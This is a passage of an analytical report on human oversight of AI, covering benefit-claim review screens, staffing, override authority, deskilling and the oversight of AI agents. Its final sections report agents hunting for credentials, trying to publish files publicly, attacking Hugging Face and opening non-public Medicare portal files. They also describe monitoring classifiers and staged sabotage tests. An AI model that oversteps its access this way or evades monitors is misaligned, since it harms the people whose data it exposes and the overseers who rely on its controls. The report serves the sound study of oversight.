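When the AI was right, people with a single suggestion chose correctly 86.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for those who saw the arguments. They were also faster, with a median time of 204 seconds compared with 236. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the study couldn't rule out a real loss. The arguments didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports either.

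Most recommendations are correct, so a small loss on those can matter more than a large gain on the wrong ones. The table applies the differences from both experiments to 1,000 benefit claims, 60 of which have a wrong recommendation.

| Change to the screen | Gain when the AI is wrong | Loss when the AI is right | Errors prevented | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first (Yan) | 16.2 points | 1.0 point | 10 | 9 |
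| Arguments for several options (Sekwenz and colleagues) | 28.0 points | 4.7 points | 17 | 44 |

If every mistake were equally bad, judging first would make almost no difference, and showing the arguments would do harm. Both changes are worthwhile if missing an error does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound recommendation, as in the earlier seeded-error example. These figures are only a rough guide, because both losses may really be zero and people in the experiments saw wrong advice far more often than a caseworker would.

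The software could also help caseworkers gather evidence and leave the decision entirely to them. Magesh and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. A language model suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant and the employer, which staff could edit. Staff rated the tool highly, and their work was much better than in past cases. But staff in the trial who worked without AI did equally good work just as quickly, so a comparison with past cases alone would have made the tool look like a success.

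### The same accuracy with a different threshold

A screen can also change how much evidence people need before they reach a conclusion, even if their accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller tested this in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a particular theme was present. One of the five groups had no AI. Three received recommendations, one with nothing added, one with explanations and uncertainty cues, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth explored the evidence without a recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

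The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity (how well they told real themes from false ones). They did differ in criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs to accept that a theme is present. Compared with no AI, recommendations alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. Without a recommendation, the criterion did not differ significantly from the unaided group's.

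Suppose 100 of 200 claimants have undeclared income. With one screen, a caseworker identifies 60 of them and accuses 10 honest claimants. With another, she identifies 70 and accuses 20 honest claimants. She is right about 150 claimants either way, and her sensitivity is nearly the same. But with the second screen her criterion is about 0.35 lower, and she accuses twice as many honest people.

The study can't show whether a lower threshold is worse, because that depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The unaided participants were very cautious, so accepting more themes may have corrected some of their misses. But in a benefits office, missing undeclared income may well be less harmful than accusing an honest family.

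Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge didn't predict their threshold. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since all the participants were lay people solving word puzzles. The approach without recommendations also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for recommendations alone.

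### Rejecting, correcting, escalating and stopping

None of these experiments compared ways of overriding or stopping a system, so the design of the controls rests mostly on judgement. Rejecting the system's recommendation should take no more effort than confirming it, or doubtful refusals will get through. The office could ask caseworkers for a short reason whether they confirm or reject. At one minute each, that adds about 17 hours of work per 1,000 claims, so the office might ask only on a random sample of claims, regardless of the decision.

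The reviewer should also be able to report an error without fixing it. She may see that a payslip contradicts the recorded income but not know the correct benefit. If the software won't accept a rejection until she calculates the right amount, she has a reason to let the error through. In Chohlas-Wood's simulated process, the reviewer sends a confirmed error back to the original caseworker, who can correct it and learn from it. This takes longer than having the reviewer fix it on the spot.

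An escalation button should pause the decision while a specialist reviews it. Otherwise, the claimant may receive a refusal before the specialist opens the file. The specialist's answer should also go back to the reviewer who escalated the case, so she can learn whether her doubt was justified.

The stop control needs to let a reviewer hold some of the software's output without holding all of it. Suppose a caseworker discovers that the software is using an outdated income limit, and 200 letters are due to go out that evening. If 12 are wrong, stopping them all delays 188 correct ones. Delaying a payment by a day may make someone late with the rent, while delaying a refusal does little harm. She could therefore hold the refusals and let the payments go, with a named manager responsible for restarting the letters. Somebody should also try the control on test files, because a stop button that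 isn't connected to the letter system is one of the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

### Keeping the work engaging

Caseworkers also have to want to keep checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops, with three participants each, on what would make such work bearable. The 12 participants were computer science students and psychology researchers with experience of grading. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

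Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One blamed the layout, saying it looked so much like an exam to grade that they fell back into old habits.

The researchers interpreted these reactions using SMART, a model of work design. It holds that good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. The model helps explain how a feature of the screen might affect motivation. For example, an overseer who never learns what her corrections achieved has little sense of mastery and may come to find the work meaningless. Motivation bears on what Sterz and colleagues call self-control and fitting intentions, which a better explanation of the AI's output wouldn't supply.

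Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations and illustrated them with features from the prototypes:

- Filters bring up varied or important cases, such as students just below the pass mark.
- There is a button for changing a grade but none for accepting one, so that people don't feel obliged to regrade everything.
- Overseers find errors first and fix them later, or ask the AI to re-evaluate an answer.
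- The screen shows what their interventions changed.
- They can share unusual answers with colleagues and add encouraging comments for students.

Some participants also wanted a human-like AI to talk to, but the researchers warn that this could increase bias. They present the considerations as points for reflection, and nobody tested whether the prototypes kept people motivated or helped them catch errors. Removing the "accept" button works better for a system that acts unless someone stops it than for an office where a caseworker must approve every claim. Reviewers who can choose their cases may leave the dull ones unread. One participant disliked taking points away from students, and a caseworker might likewise avoid checking generous grants because they would dislike reducing them.

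### Two versions of the caseworker's screen

On a poorly designed screen, a caseworker who opens a claim sees "REFUSE, 98% certain" above three fluent paragraphs. The payslips are in another program. "Confirm" is already selected, and "Reject" opens a form.

| Part of the screen | Better version | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | Claims with specific discrepancies, plus random refusals and grants | Simulation for the flags; judgement for the random share |
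| Order | On selected claims, she enters a decision and a reason before seeing the recommendation | An experiment with trainee teachers; judgement for which claims |
| Uncertainty | "Income record two years old; latest payslip missing" | Evidence that scores alone often fail to help; judgement for this wording |
| Explanation | Evidence for granting and for refusing, with each point linked to a document | Experiments, mostly with lay people |
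| Rejecting and correcting | Confirming and rejecting take equal effort, and she can report an error without fixing it | Judgement; one workshop group also separated finding from fixing |
| Escalating and stopping | Escalation holds the decision, and a stop holds refusals while payments continue | Judgement |
| Feedback | Results of rechecked claims and of her own corrections | Work design theory and the workshops |

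Few offices have enough staff time for caseworkers to judge every claim before seeing the software's recommendation. If caseworkers judged first only when the software recommended refusal, they would soon realise what the extra step meant, so the office would have to include some recommended grants. If 300 of 1,000 recommendations were refusals, the office could add 300 randomly chosen grants. Caseworkers could then not tell from the step which recommendation to expect, and they would judge first on 600 claims instead of 1,000.

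The office should compare the new screen with the old one in a seeded-error test and record how long each review takes. Detecting a gain as large as the 16 points in Yan's experiment would take about 130 seeded errors per screen, while detecting a ten-point gain would take about 350. The office should introduce the changes one at a time if it wants to know which ones helped.

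## Staffing, training and authority

Caseworkers with a well-designed screen may still review recommendations poorly if they don't have time to open the payslips or if they expect trouble for rejecting a recommendation.

### How many reviewers the work needs

Suppose a national benefits office receives 1,200 claims a day, mostly simple ones that a caseworker can check properly in 4 minutes. That makes 80 hours of review a day. A caseworker who works 6 hours a day and spends 80% of that time on reviews does 4.8 hours of review, so the office needs 17 reviewers at work each day. If holidays and illness keep each reviewer away 15% of the time, the office has to employ 20.

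Planning without the spare 20% leaves little room for absences. Fourteen reviewers who did nothing but review could handle 1,260 claims a day, but if two of them fall ill for a week, the other twelve can review only 1,080 a day, and 600 claims pile up by Friday. Once the two return, the team can clear only 60 extra claims a day, so the backlog lasts another two weeks. Meanwhile, claimants wait for their money and every reviewer has a reason to hurry.

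With 8 reviewers, the office has about 1.9 minutes per claim. It could still truthfully tell parliament that a person reviews every claim. The table compares its options, assuming that 360 of the 1,200 recommendations are refusals and that deciding a claim without the software takes 15 minutes.

| Option | What happens to the 1,200 claims | Staff at work each day |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | All get 1.9 minutes | 8 |
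| More staff | All get 4 minutes | 17 |
| Fewer cases sent to review | All 360 refusals and 216 grants get 4 minutes; 624 grants take effect unread | 8 |
| Sampling | A random 576 get 4 minutes | 8 |
| Less automation | 576 get a recommendation and a 4-minute review; caseworkers decide 624 without software | 41 |

Rushing through every claim can catch more errors than properly reviewing only some of them. If a 4-minute review catches 60% of errors, reviewing a random 48% of claims (576) at that speed catches about 29% of all errors. Reviewing every claim in 1.9 minutes would catch more if reviews at that speed caught over 29% of errors. The office can test this by planting errors in claims and measuring how many reviewers catch at each speed. It would do better still by choosing which claims to review. If the 576 claims it selects contain 80% of the errors, 4-minute reviews would catch 48%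 of all errors.

Reviewers often sample decisions after they have taken effect. The EDPS objects that the harm may already be done by then, and that people outside the sample get no check at all. Holding every letter for a day would let reviewers check the sample before the decisions take effect. For people outside the sample, the EDPS can only suggest reducing the risk, for example by sampling more heavily where the system's confidence is low.

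Reducing automation requires the most staff in this example, but the office could reduce it only for claims that the software handles badly. If 100 claims a day came from seasonal workers, deciding them by hand would take 25 hours and save nearly 7 hours of review, so the office would need about four more caseworkers.

*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) describes how companies make such choices, based on interviews with ten managers in Spain who oversee AI in businesses such as airlines, hotels, shops and banks. The companies decide how to involve people by considering how much a decision matters and how often it comes up. A hotel chain's software may set a price for each room type, rate, hotel and future date every day, which is too many for people to check, so they look only at the exceptions the system flags. When cases often need a person, the company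 makes people part of the decision process and needs someone else to oversee the whole process. On this view, the benefits office needs an analyst to oversee the process as well as its 17 reviewers.

Salgado-Criado offers no staffing formula, and most of the managers interviewed worked with low-risk systems, where a mistake might mean an overpriced hotel room. When a system can't explain a doubtful case, their companies often ask the customer for more documents instead of announcing a decision. This practice would be worrying in a benefits office, where a caseworker with a long queue could do the same. Her backlog would shrink, while a claimant with a valid claim spent another fortnight looking for a rental contract.

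### The power to say no

To overrule a recommendation, a caseworker needs a rule that allows it, a payment system that acts on her decision, and a manager who tolerates it. In Australia's aged care system, the people who assess claimants have lost most of their power to overrule recommendations.

An assessor interviews an older person who wants subsidised care at home and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which assigns one of eight funding levels. An internal note in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) says that assessment delegates "decide" the level, using methods the rules prescribe. But the department's *Statement on automated administrative actions* (2025) describes these decisions as automated.

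Under guidance from May 2025, assessors could still accept or adjust the tool's results (HelloCare, 2025). But a Senate inquiry heard that the decision to remove this power was made before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The removal took effect on 1 November 2025. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that assessors can now override the tool only in a few predefined circumstances, and that the Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating complaints.

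In *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026), the minister defends the tool by saying that it relies on the advice assessors document and does not replace it. The tool also aims for consistency across the country. This is a reasonable goal, because people with the same needs should get the same funding, and overrides can introduce an assessor's own biases. HelloCare (2026) reports 989 requests for review since November 2025 and describes a bill to restore the override. The requests alone don't show how many classifications were wrong. Still, an assessor who recognises a wrong result and can't change it lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. A government may want assessors only to collect information, but then it shouldn't count them as overseers.

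Reviewers can also have the formal power to override a system but be unable to use it. Poland's client advisors could override the algorithm that sorted job seekers, but the EDPS says they faced excessive workloads, insufficient training, a lack of clear guidelines on when to override it, and pressure from managers.

### Why agreeing is safer

According to the EDPS, operators may choose not to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. Suppose a caseworker expects five times as much blame for wrongly rejecting a recommendation as for wrongly confirming one, because part of the blame for a wrong confirmation would fall on the software. To minimise blame, she should reject only when she is more than 83% sure that the software is wrong. But if a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, as in the earlier examples, claimants would be better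 off if she rejected whenever the chance of an error exceeded 9%. If she were 50% sure that a refusal was wrong, she would therefore protect herself by confirming it, at the claimant's expense.

Making the caseworker liable for wrong confirmations as well as wrong rejections would treat both mistakes equally, but it might also make her a scapegoat. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. It would be fairer to judge either mistake by what the caseworker could have known in the time she had.

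Targets can push a reviewer towards agreeing with the AI. If she has to finish 70 claims a day and a rejection takes ten minutes longer than a confirmation, six rejections add an hour to her work. Salgado-Criado found that companies often judge the analysts who oversee AI by business results, which also depend on things the analysts don't control. Reviewers may adopt their employer's goals even without a target. The EDPS notes that in the Joint Research Centre's study of hiring and lending, professionals tended to put the company's interests above fairness.

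A caseworker who rejects far more of an AI system's recommendations than her colleagues do may be careless, or she may be the only one reading the files. The office should recheck a sample of her decisions before anyone speaks to her about her rejection rate, and do the same for colleagues who almost never reject anything. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show whether the officers agreed with the system or deferred to it.

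Stopping the whole system requires more authority than rejecting one recommendation, because a mistaken stop may delay hundreds of payments. But if only the manager responsible for the backlog can stop the system, the decision belongs to the person with the most to lose from a stop. The office could let a duty officer outside that manager's team halt one type of decision for a few hours while senior staff decide whether to extend the halt.

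### What training can do

Telling people that AI can be wrong has a poor record of preventing overreliance. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study followed a discriminatory model despite a warning, and physicians were misled by planted errors even after a 20-hour AI literacy course. Providing no training is hardly better. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, and the EDPS says that some followed its recommendations without critical evaluation.

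Practice with known failures looks more promising. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers cases in which the system was wrong and teaching them how to respond. It cites research on process control in which experiencing failures during training reduced automation bias, but gives no figure for the size or duration of the benefit. An office also can't assume that people who check benefit claims would respond to such training in the same way as people who monitor industrial processes.

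The practice files should include sound recommendations as well, or caseworkers may simply learn to reject more of everything.

Airport screeners get this practice on the job. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The benefits office could give similar feedback on some of its seeded errors. For example, a caseworker who had just confirmed a refusal would learn that the payslip on page 12 contradicted it.

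To see how long the benefit of training lasts, the office could test its reviewers before the training and again one, three and six months after it. If each of the 17 reviewers received one seeded error a day, they would review about 130 in eight working days, enough to detect a change of roughly 16 percentage points in the hit rate. The later tests matter because, according to Salgado-Criado, companies examine more cases in detail when a system is new and relax as it proves reliable. A single course before launch therefore reaches reviewers when they are probably most alert anyway.

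### Losing the skill to decide alone

Reviewers also need to be able to work without the system. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots, who lacked adequate training in flying by hand in such conditions, failed to correct a stall, and all 228 people on board died. A benefits office would face a much milder version of this problem if its server went down and caseworkers who had only confirmed recommendations for two years had to decide claims themselves.

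The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, done on days when the AI was off. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

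The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free appointments for people on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the later examinations that used AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3%, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the earlier period. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of AI's apparent benefit in earlier trials came from doctors getting worse without it. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study also has no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

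*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss of skill. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. The trial doesn't rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

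The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, which would also explain how doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience could get worse within three months. The Polish study is more relevant to a benefits office that keeps its software, because its caseworkers would only occasionally decide claims without it.

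People who learn with AI may not be worse off. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. It is too early to apply any of these results to benefit claims, where the work depends more on knowing rules than on spotting shapes.

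The office can guard against skill loss by having caseworkers decide one claim in twenty without the software. These 60 claims a day would take 15 minutes each instead of 4, adding 11 hours of daily work, or two to three more people. The office could also use them to measure how well caseworkers decide claims without the software.

### Second readers

The AI Act requires two people to confirm the results of certain biometric identification systems, and other organisations use a second reader voluntarily. The EDPS distinguishes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". In a sequential check, one person decides and a colleague then confirms or challenges the decision. In a parallel check, both judge the case without knowing each other's answer.

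The benefit of a second reader depends on her independence and on what the office does when the two readers disagree. The table pairs the earlier Reviewer A, who caught 30 of 50 errors and rejected 38 of 950 sound recommendations, with an equally good colleague. It again treats a missed error as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected | Total cost |
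|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 38 | 238 |
| Two independent reviewers; one rejection is enough | 42 | 74 | 154 |
| Two independent reviewers; both must reject | 18 | 2 | 322 |
| The colleague copies the first decision | 30 | 38 | 238 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before the office rejects a recommendation works worse than having one reviewer. Requiring a second signature only on rejections creates much the same problem, because the second reviewer can block a rejection but can never catch an error that the first reviewer missed.

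Two reviewers who never see each other's answers may still miss the same errors. If Reviewer A missed 20 errors because her attention wandered at random, a colleague would catch about 12 of them. But if 18 of those 20 files contained no evidence of the error, the colleague could catch at most two, however carefully she read. Calling the claimant's employer would then help more than having another person read the same file.

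The EDPS considers sequential checks well suited to administrative decisions, where there is time for deliberate review. Judging by the table, it still seems better to hide the first decision from the second reviewer. She can read the file a day later, as long as she records her own answer before seeing the first one, and a third person can settle disagreements. Having two people read every file would take 34 reviewers instead of 17, while a second reading of only the 360 refusals would take five more reviewers than the current 17.

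### Teams and rotation

A group may be better than one more person reading files at finding problems that no single file reveals. The managers Salgado-Criado interviewed often preferred groups for monitoring a system's overall behaviour and individuals for scrutinising specific decisions. A group in the benefits office could include a caseworker, an analyst and someone who handles appeals, because each sees different evidence.

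An oversight group without power achieves little, however expert its members are. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS says the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Laux recommends limiting overseers' terms so that they don't come to share the interests of the organisation they check. But rotation removes people who have learned where the software tends to fail, and Salgado-Criado warns that high turnover is risky if newcomers are poorly prepared. Overlapping terms would help, with a new overseer working beside the old one for a month and practising on errors the office has already found. Salgado-Criado also suggests that overseers could swap roles with the people who make decisions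 using the AI system. A caseworker who spent a month rechecking her colleagues' decisions would see which errors they tend to miss, though she shouldn't recheck her own.

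## Overseeing AI agents

A caseworker who checks recommendations judges one thing per claim. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code terminal, would give her far more to check. Suppose the benefits office buys an agent that opens each claim, looks up tax records, writes to employers, corrects the file, calculates the benefit and sends the letter. At 40 actions per claim, 1,200 claims a day come to 48,000 actions. Reading each action for 10 seconds would take 133 hours a day, compared with 80 hours for a proper review of every claim as a whole.

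Small risks also add up. If each action has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, a task of 300 actions has about a 26% chance of doing harm at least once. Some of that harm is permanent. The caseworker can reverse a refusal that is still on her screen, but nobody can take back an email already sent to a claimant's employer.

Some harm is visible only when someone looks at several actions together. Suppose an agent is handling a claim from a woman who has left her violent husband, and he owns the firm she worked for. The agent adds her new address to her file, then sends the firm a routine request for payslips with a summary of the file attached. The office updates addresses and requests payslips hundreds of times a day, so a reviewer who saw each action separately might well approve both, and the husband would learn where she lives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code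 auto mode* gives a programming example adapted from the company's incident log. An agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. Opening a settings file is usually harmless, but searching through such files for a password the user never offered is not.

Most of the evidence on how people handle agents comes from programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that programming accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, and that no other field exceeds a few percent.

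### Approving every action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to an earlier company post. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. However, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A 97% approval rate could come from careful users if 97% of commands were fine, or from users who clicked without reading and occasionally cancelled out of impatience. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe commands, but still suspects that many users approve them by reflex.

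The rate also leaves out commands that users have allowed to run without a permission request. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests disabled. If the rules cover only harmless commands, the remaining requests are riskier than average and a 97% approval rate is more worrying. If they cover dangerous ones, the rate leaves out the main problem, which is dangerous commands running without approval. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of internal users of its programming agent, Codex, automatically allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start a program that does almost anything. It attributes careless approvals to fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

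Anthropic resolved some of this ambiguity with what was effectively a seeded-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

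These figures are Anthropic's own, published to justify a change to its product. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they rejected safe commands. Programmers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, but they would have to do much better, all day long, for approval of every action to be a reliable safeguard.

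### Approving plans and risky actions

Asking for approval less often gives people more time for each request. One way to ask less often is to have people approve a plan instead of each action. Anthropic recommends this for tasks with dozens of actions because users tune out repeated requests. A caseworker could read a ten-line plan for a claim and notice that it includes writing to the husband's firm.

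A plan can't cover everything an agent will do when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A reviewer would have had little reason to reject a plan to save the report to the drive. An automated check blocked the publication and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

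The other way is to ask only about actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. Claude Code's "auto mode" sorts actions like this:

- Actions that only read or search go ahead.
- Changes to files within the project also go ahead, because programmers can review them and restore earlier versions.
- An AI classifier checks most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, and blocks those that look dangerous or that the user hasn't authorised.
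- After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

At the benefits office, the agent could read tax records and draft letters freely but would need a caseworker's approval to contact an employer or send a refusal. If 2 of its 40 actions per claim needed approval, caseworkers would have 2,400 requests a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 80 hours a day, which the office's 17 reviewers could manage.

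The sorting is a weak point, because nobody reviews a harmful action that the office has classed as safe. The request also has to show what led up to it. A caseworker who sees only "Ask employer for payslips" has no reason to object, but might do so after seeing the attachment and the recent change of address.

An office can reduce the number of actions that need approval by making more of them reversible. It could hold letters until the evening, for example, or keep deleted records for 30 days. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. An office that buys an agent can make some of the same choices through the permissions it grants.

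### Watching and interrupting

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent work without approving each action more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more, according to The Decoder's account of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns. Among people who had used Claude Code for roughly 750 sessions, those figures were more than 40% and about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

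That may be right, but the interruption rate is nearly as ambiguous as the approval rate. In 32% of interruptions, people were supplying technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they already had enough help to continue alone. A user who interrupts often may be guiding the work well without preventing any harm, and one who never interrupts may not be watching.

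Watching agents is also difficult when they work fast or for a long time. The typical stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. An agent that acted every three seconds would take 900 actions in 45 minutes, and few people can stay attentive for that long. Even if an attentive overseer needed half a minute to notice a problem and press stop, the agent would take ten more actions first.

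People were also less involved in complex tasks. Some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of tool calls on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Agents can also stop themselves to ask a question. On the most demanding tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help with handover but much less with error detection, because an agent that has confidently misunderstood its instructions has no reason to stop. Only 11% of the pauses were requests for approval before an action.

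### Reviewing the record afterwards

Someone who reads the record of a finished task can take her time and see the whole sequence, so she would have a good chance of connecting the change of address with the request for payslips. But the email has already been sent, so her discovery can help the claimant only if she makes it before the husband acts on the email. Detection delay therefore matters more in this arrangement than in any other.

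Even a leading AI company can take days to discover what its agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, as Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. That was nine days after the attack began, and Hugging Face had found it first. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* gives a similar interval.

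An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* attributes the June and September dates to the Australian prime minister. Detection took about eight weeks, and notifying the government took nearly four more. An organisation should record these two delays separately because they have different remedies. Better monitoring can shorten the delay in detection, but the delay in notification calls for a rule about whom to notify and how soon.

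OpenAI found the Medicare case because it was reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack. A target for average detection delay would discourage such reviews.

| Arrangement | What the person judges | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | One action, before it happens | Short tasks with few actions | Attention fades, and sequences are hard to see |
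| Approve plans and risky actions | The plan, then selected actions | Tasks with a few irreversible steps | Departures from the plan, and risky actions classed as safe |
| Watch and interrupt | Actions as they happen | Slow work that people can undo | Speed and boredom |
| Review records afterwards | The whole sequence | Reversible work, and patterns across tasks | Harm may already be done |

The benefits office would probably need three of these. Caseworkers could approve letters and messages to outsiders, a duty officer could have a stop control, and an analyst could read a random sample of complete records the next morning.

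### Measuring oversight inside an AI laboratory

AI companies use agents to help develop their next AI systems, which raises the stakes of overseeing those agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking this automation. They are most interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A company with enough experts and monitoring tools to close the gap may still leave it open, for example because checking costs too much.

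Automation could move the gap in either direction. Agents leave detailed logs, and they free researchers to spend more time checking. They also produce more work to check, while researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. These six metrics bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | Data the laboratory would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
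| Tests of the oversight system | The share of sabotage attempts detected when agents follow instructions to subvert work in a sealed copy of the research environment | Doesn't show how often agents would try this unprompted |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | A survey at each major decision, such as launching a training run, on what AI contributed and who checked it | Answers are subjective, and staff may understate AI's role |
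| Researchers' time | Logs of hours spent reviewing AI output and on other work | Privacy, and hours don't show quality |
| Defects in AI output | For random samples of output: the type of review, any defects, their severity and when someone found them | Defining a defect, and tracking which parts AI produced |
| Subversion incidents | Each real attempt's date, task, model, severity, likely cause and means of detection | Agents may evade detection |
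| Permission lists | The actions agents may take with and without human approval, across all teams | Keeping one up-to-date list for many teams |

Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the decision survey, researchers' time and the permission lists, which take the least effort. None of these shows whether reviewers catch anything. The record of defects comes closest to showing that, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most work.

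Even with that record, a laboratory could misread its results, because teams will presumably review their riskiest code most thoroughly. If 5% of thoroughly reviewed changes later prove defective, compared with 2% of changes that got a quick look, thorough review may still be working well. The laboratory could find out by choosing some changes at random for an extra review and comparing them with similar changes that didn't get one.

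The staged sabotage test is much like a seeded-error test. Chan and colleagues would report the percentage of sabotage attempts that the oversight system detects, and the laboratory should also report the system's false alarms on ordinary work.

Staged tests can help a laboratory interpret its count of real incidents. Suppose it detects 30 attempts at subversion one year and 60 the next. If its detection rate in staged tests rose from 30% to 60% over the same period, agents may have made about 100 attempts each year. This estimate is valid only if real attempts are as easy to detect as staged ones, and they may well be harder.

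Laboratories may not want to publish such figures, since a record of defects or incidents could embarrass them and reveal weaknesses. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting some of the metrics confidentially to governments, possibly only as industry-wide totals.

### Using AI to review AI

An AI reviewer can assist a human reviewer or replace one. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer automatically reads every proposed change to the company's code, and many engineers also run it before submitting their work. OpenAI chose to let it miss somewhat more errors in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that bother them too often. In signal detection terms, the company raised the reviewer's criterion, the threshold for flagging an error. A benefits office that considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm might want a lower criterion, but if the extra false alarms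 lead caseworkers to ignore the tool, it won't help them catch errors.

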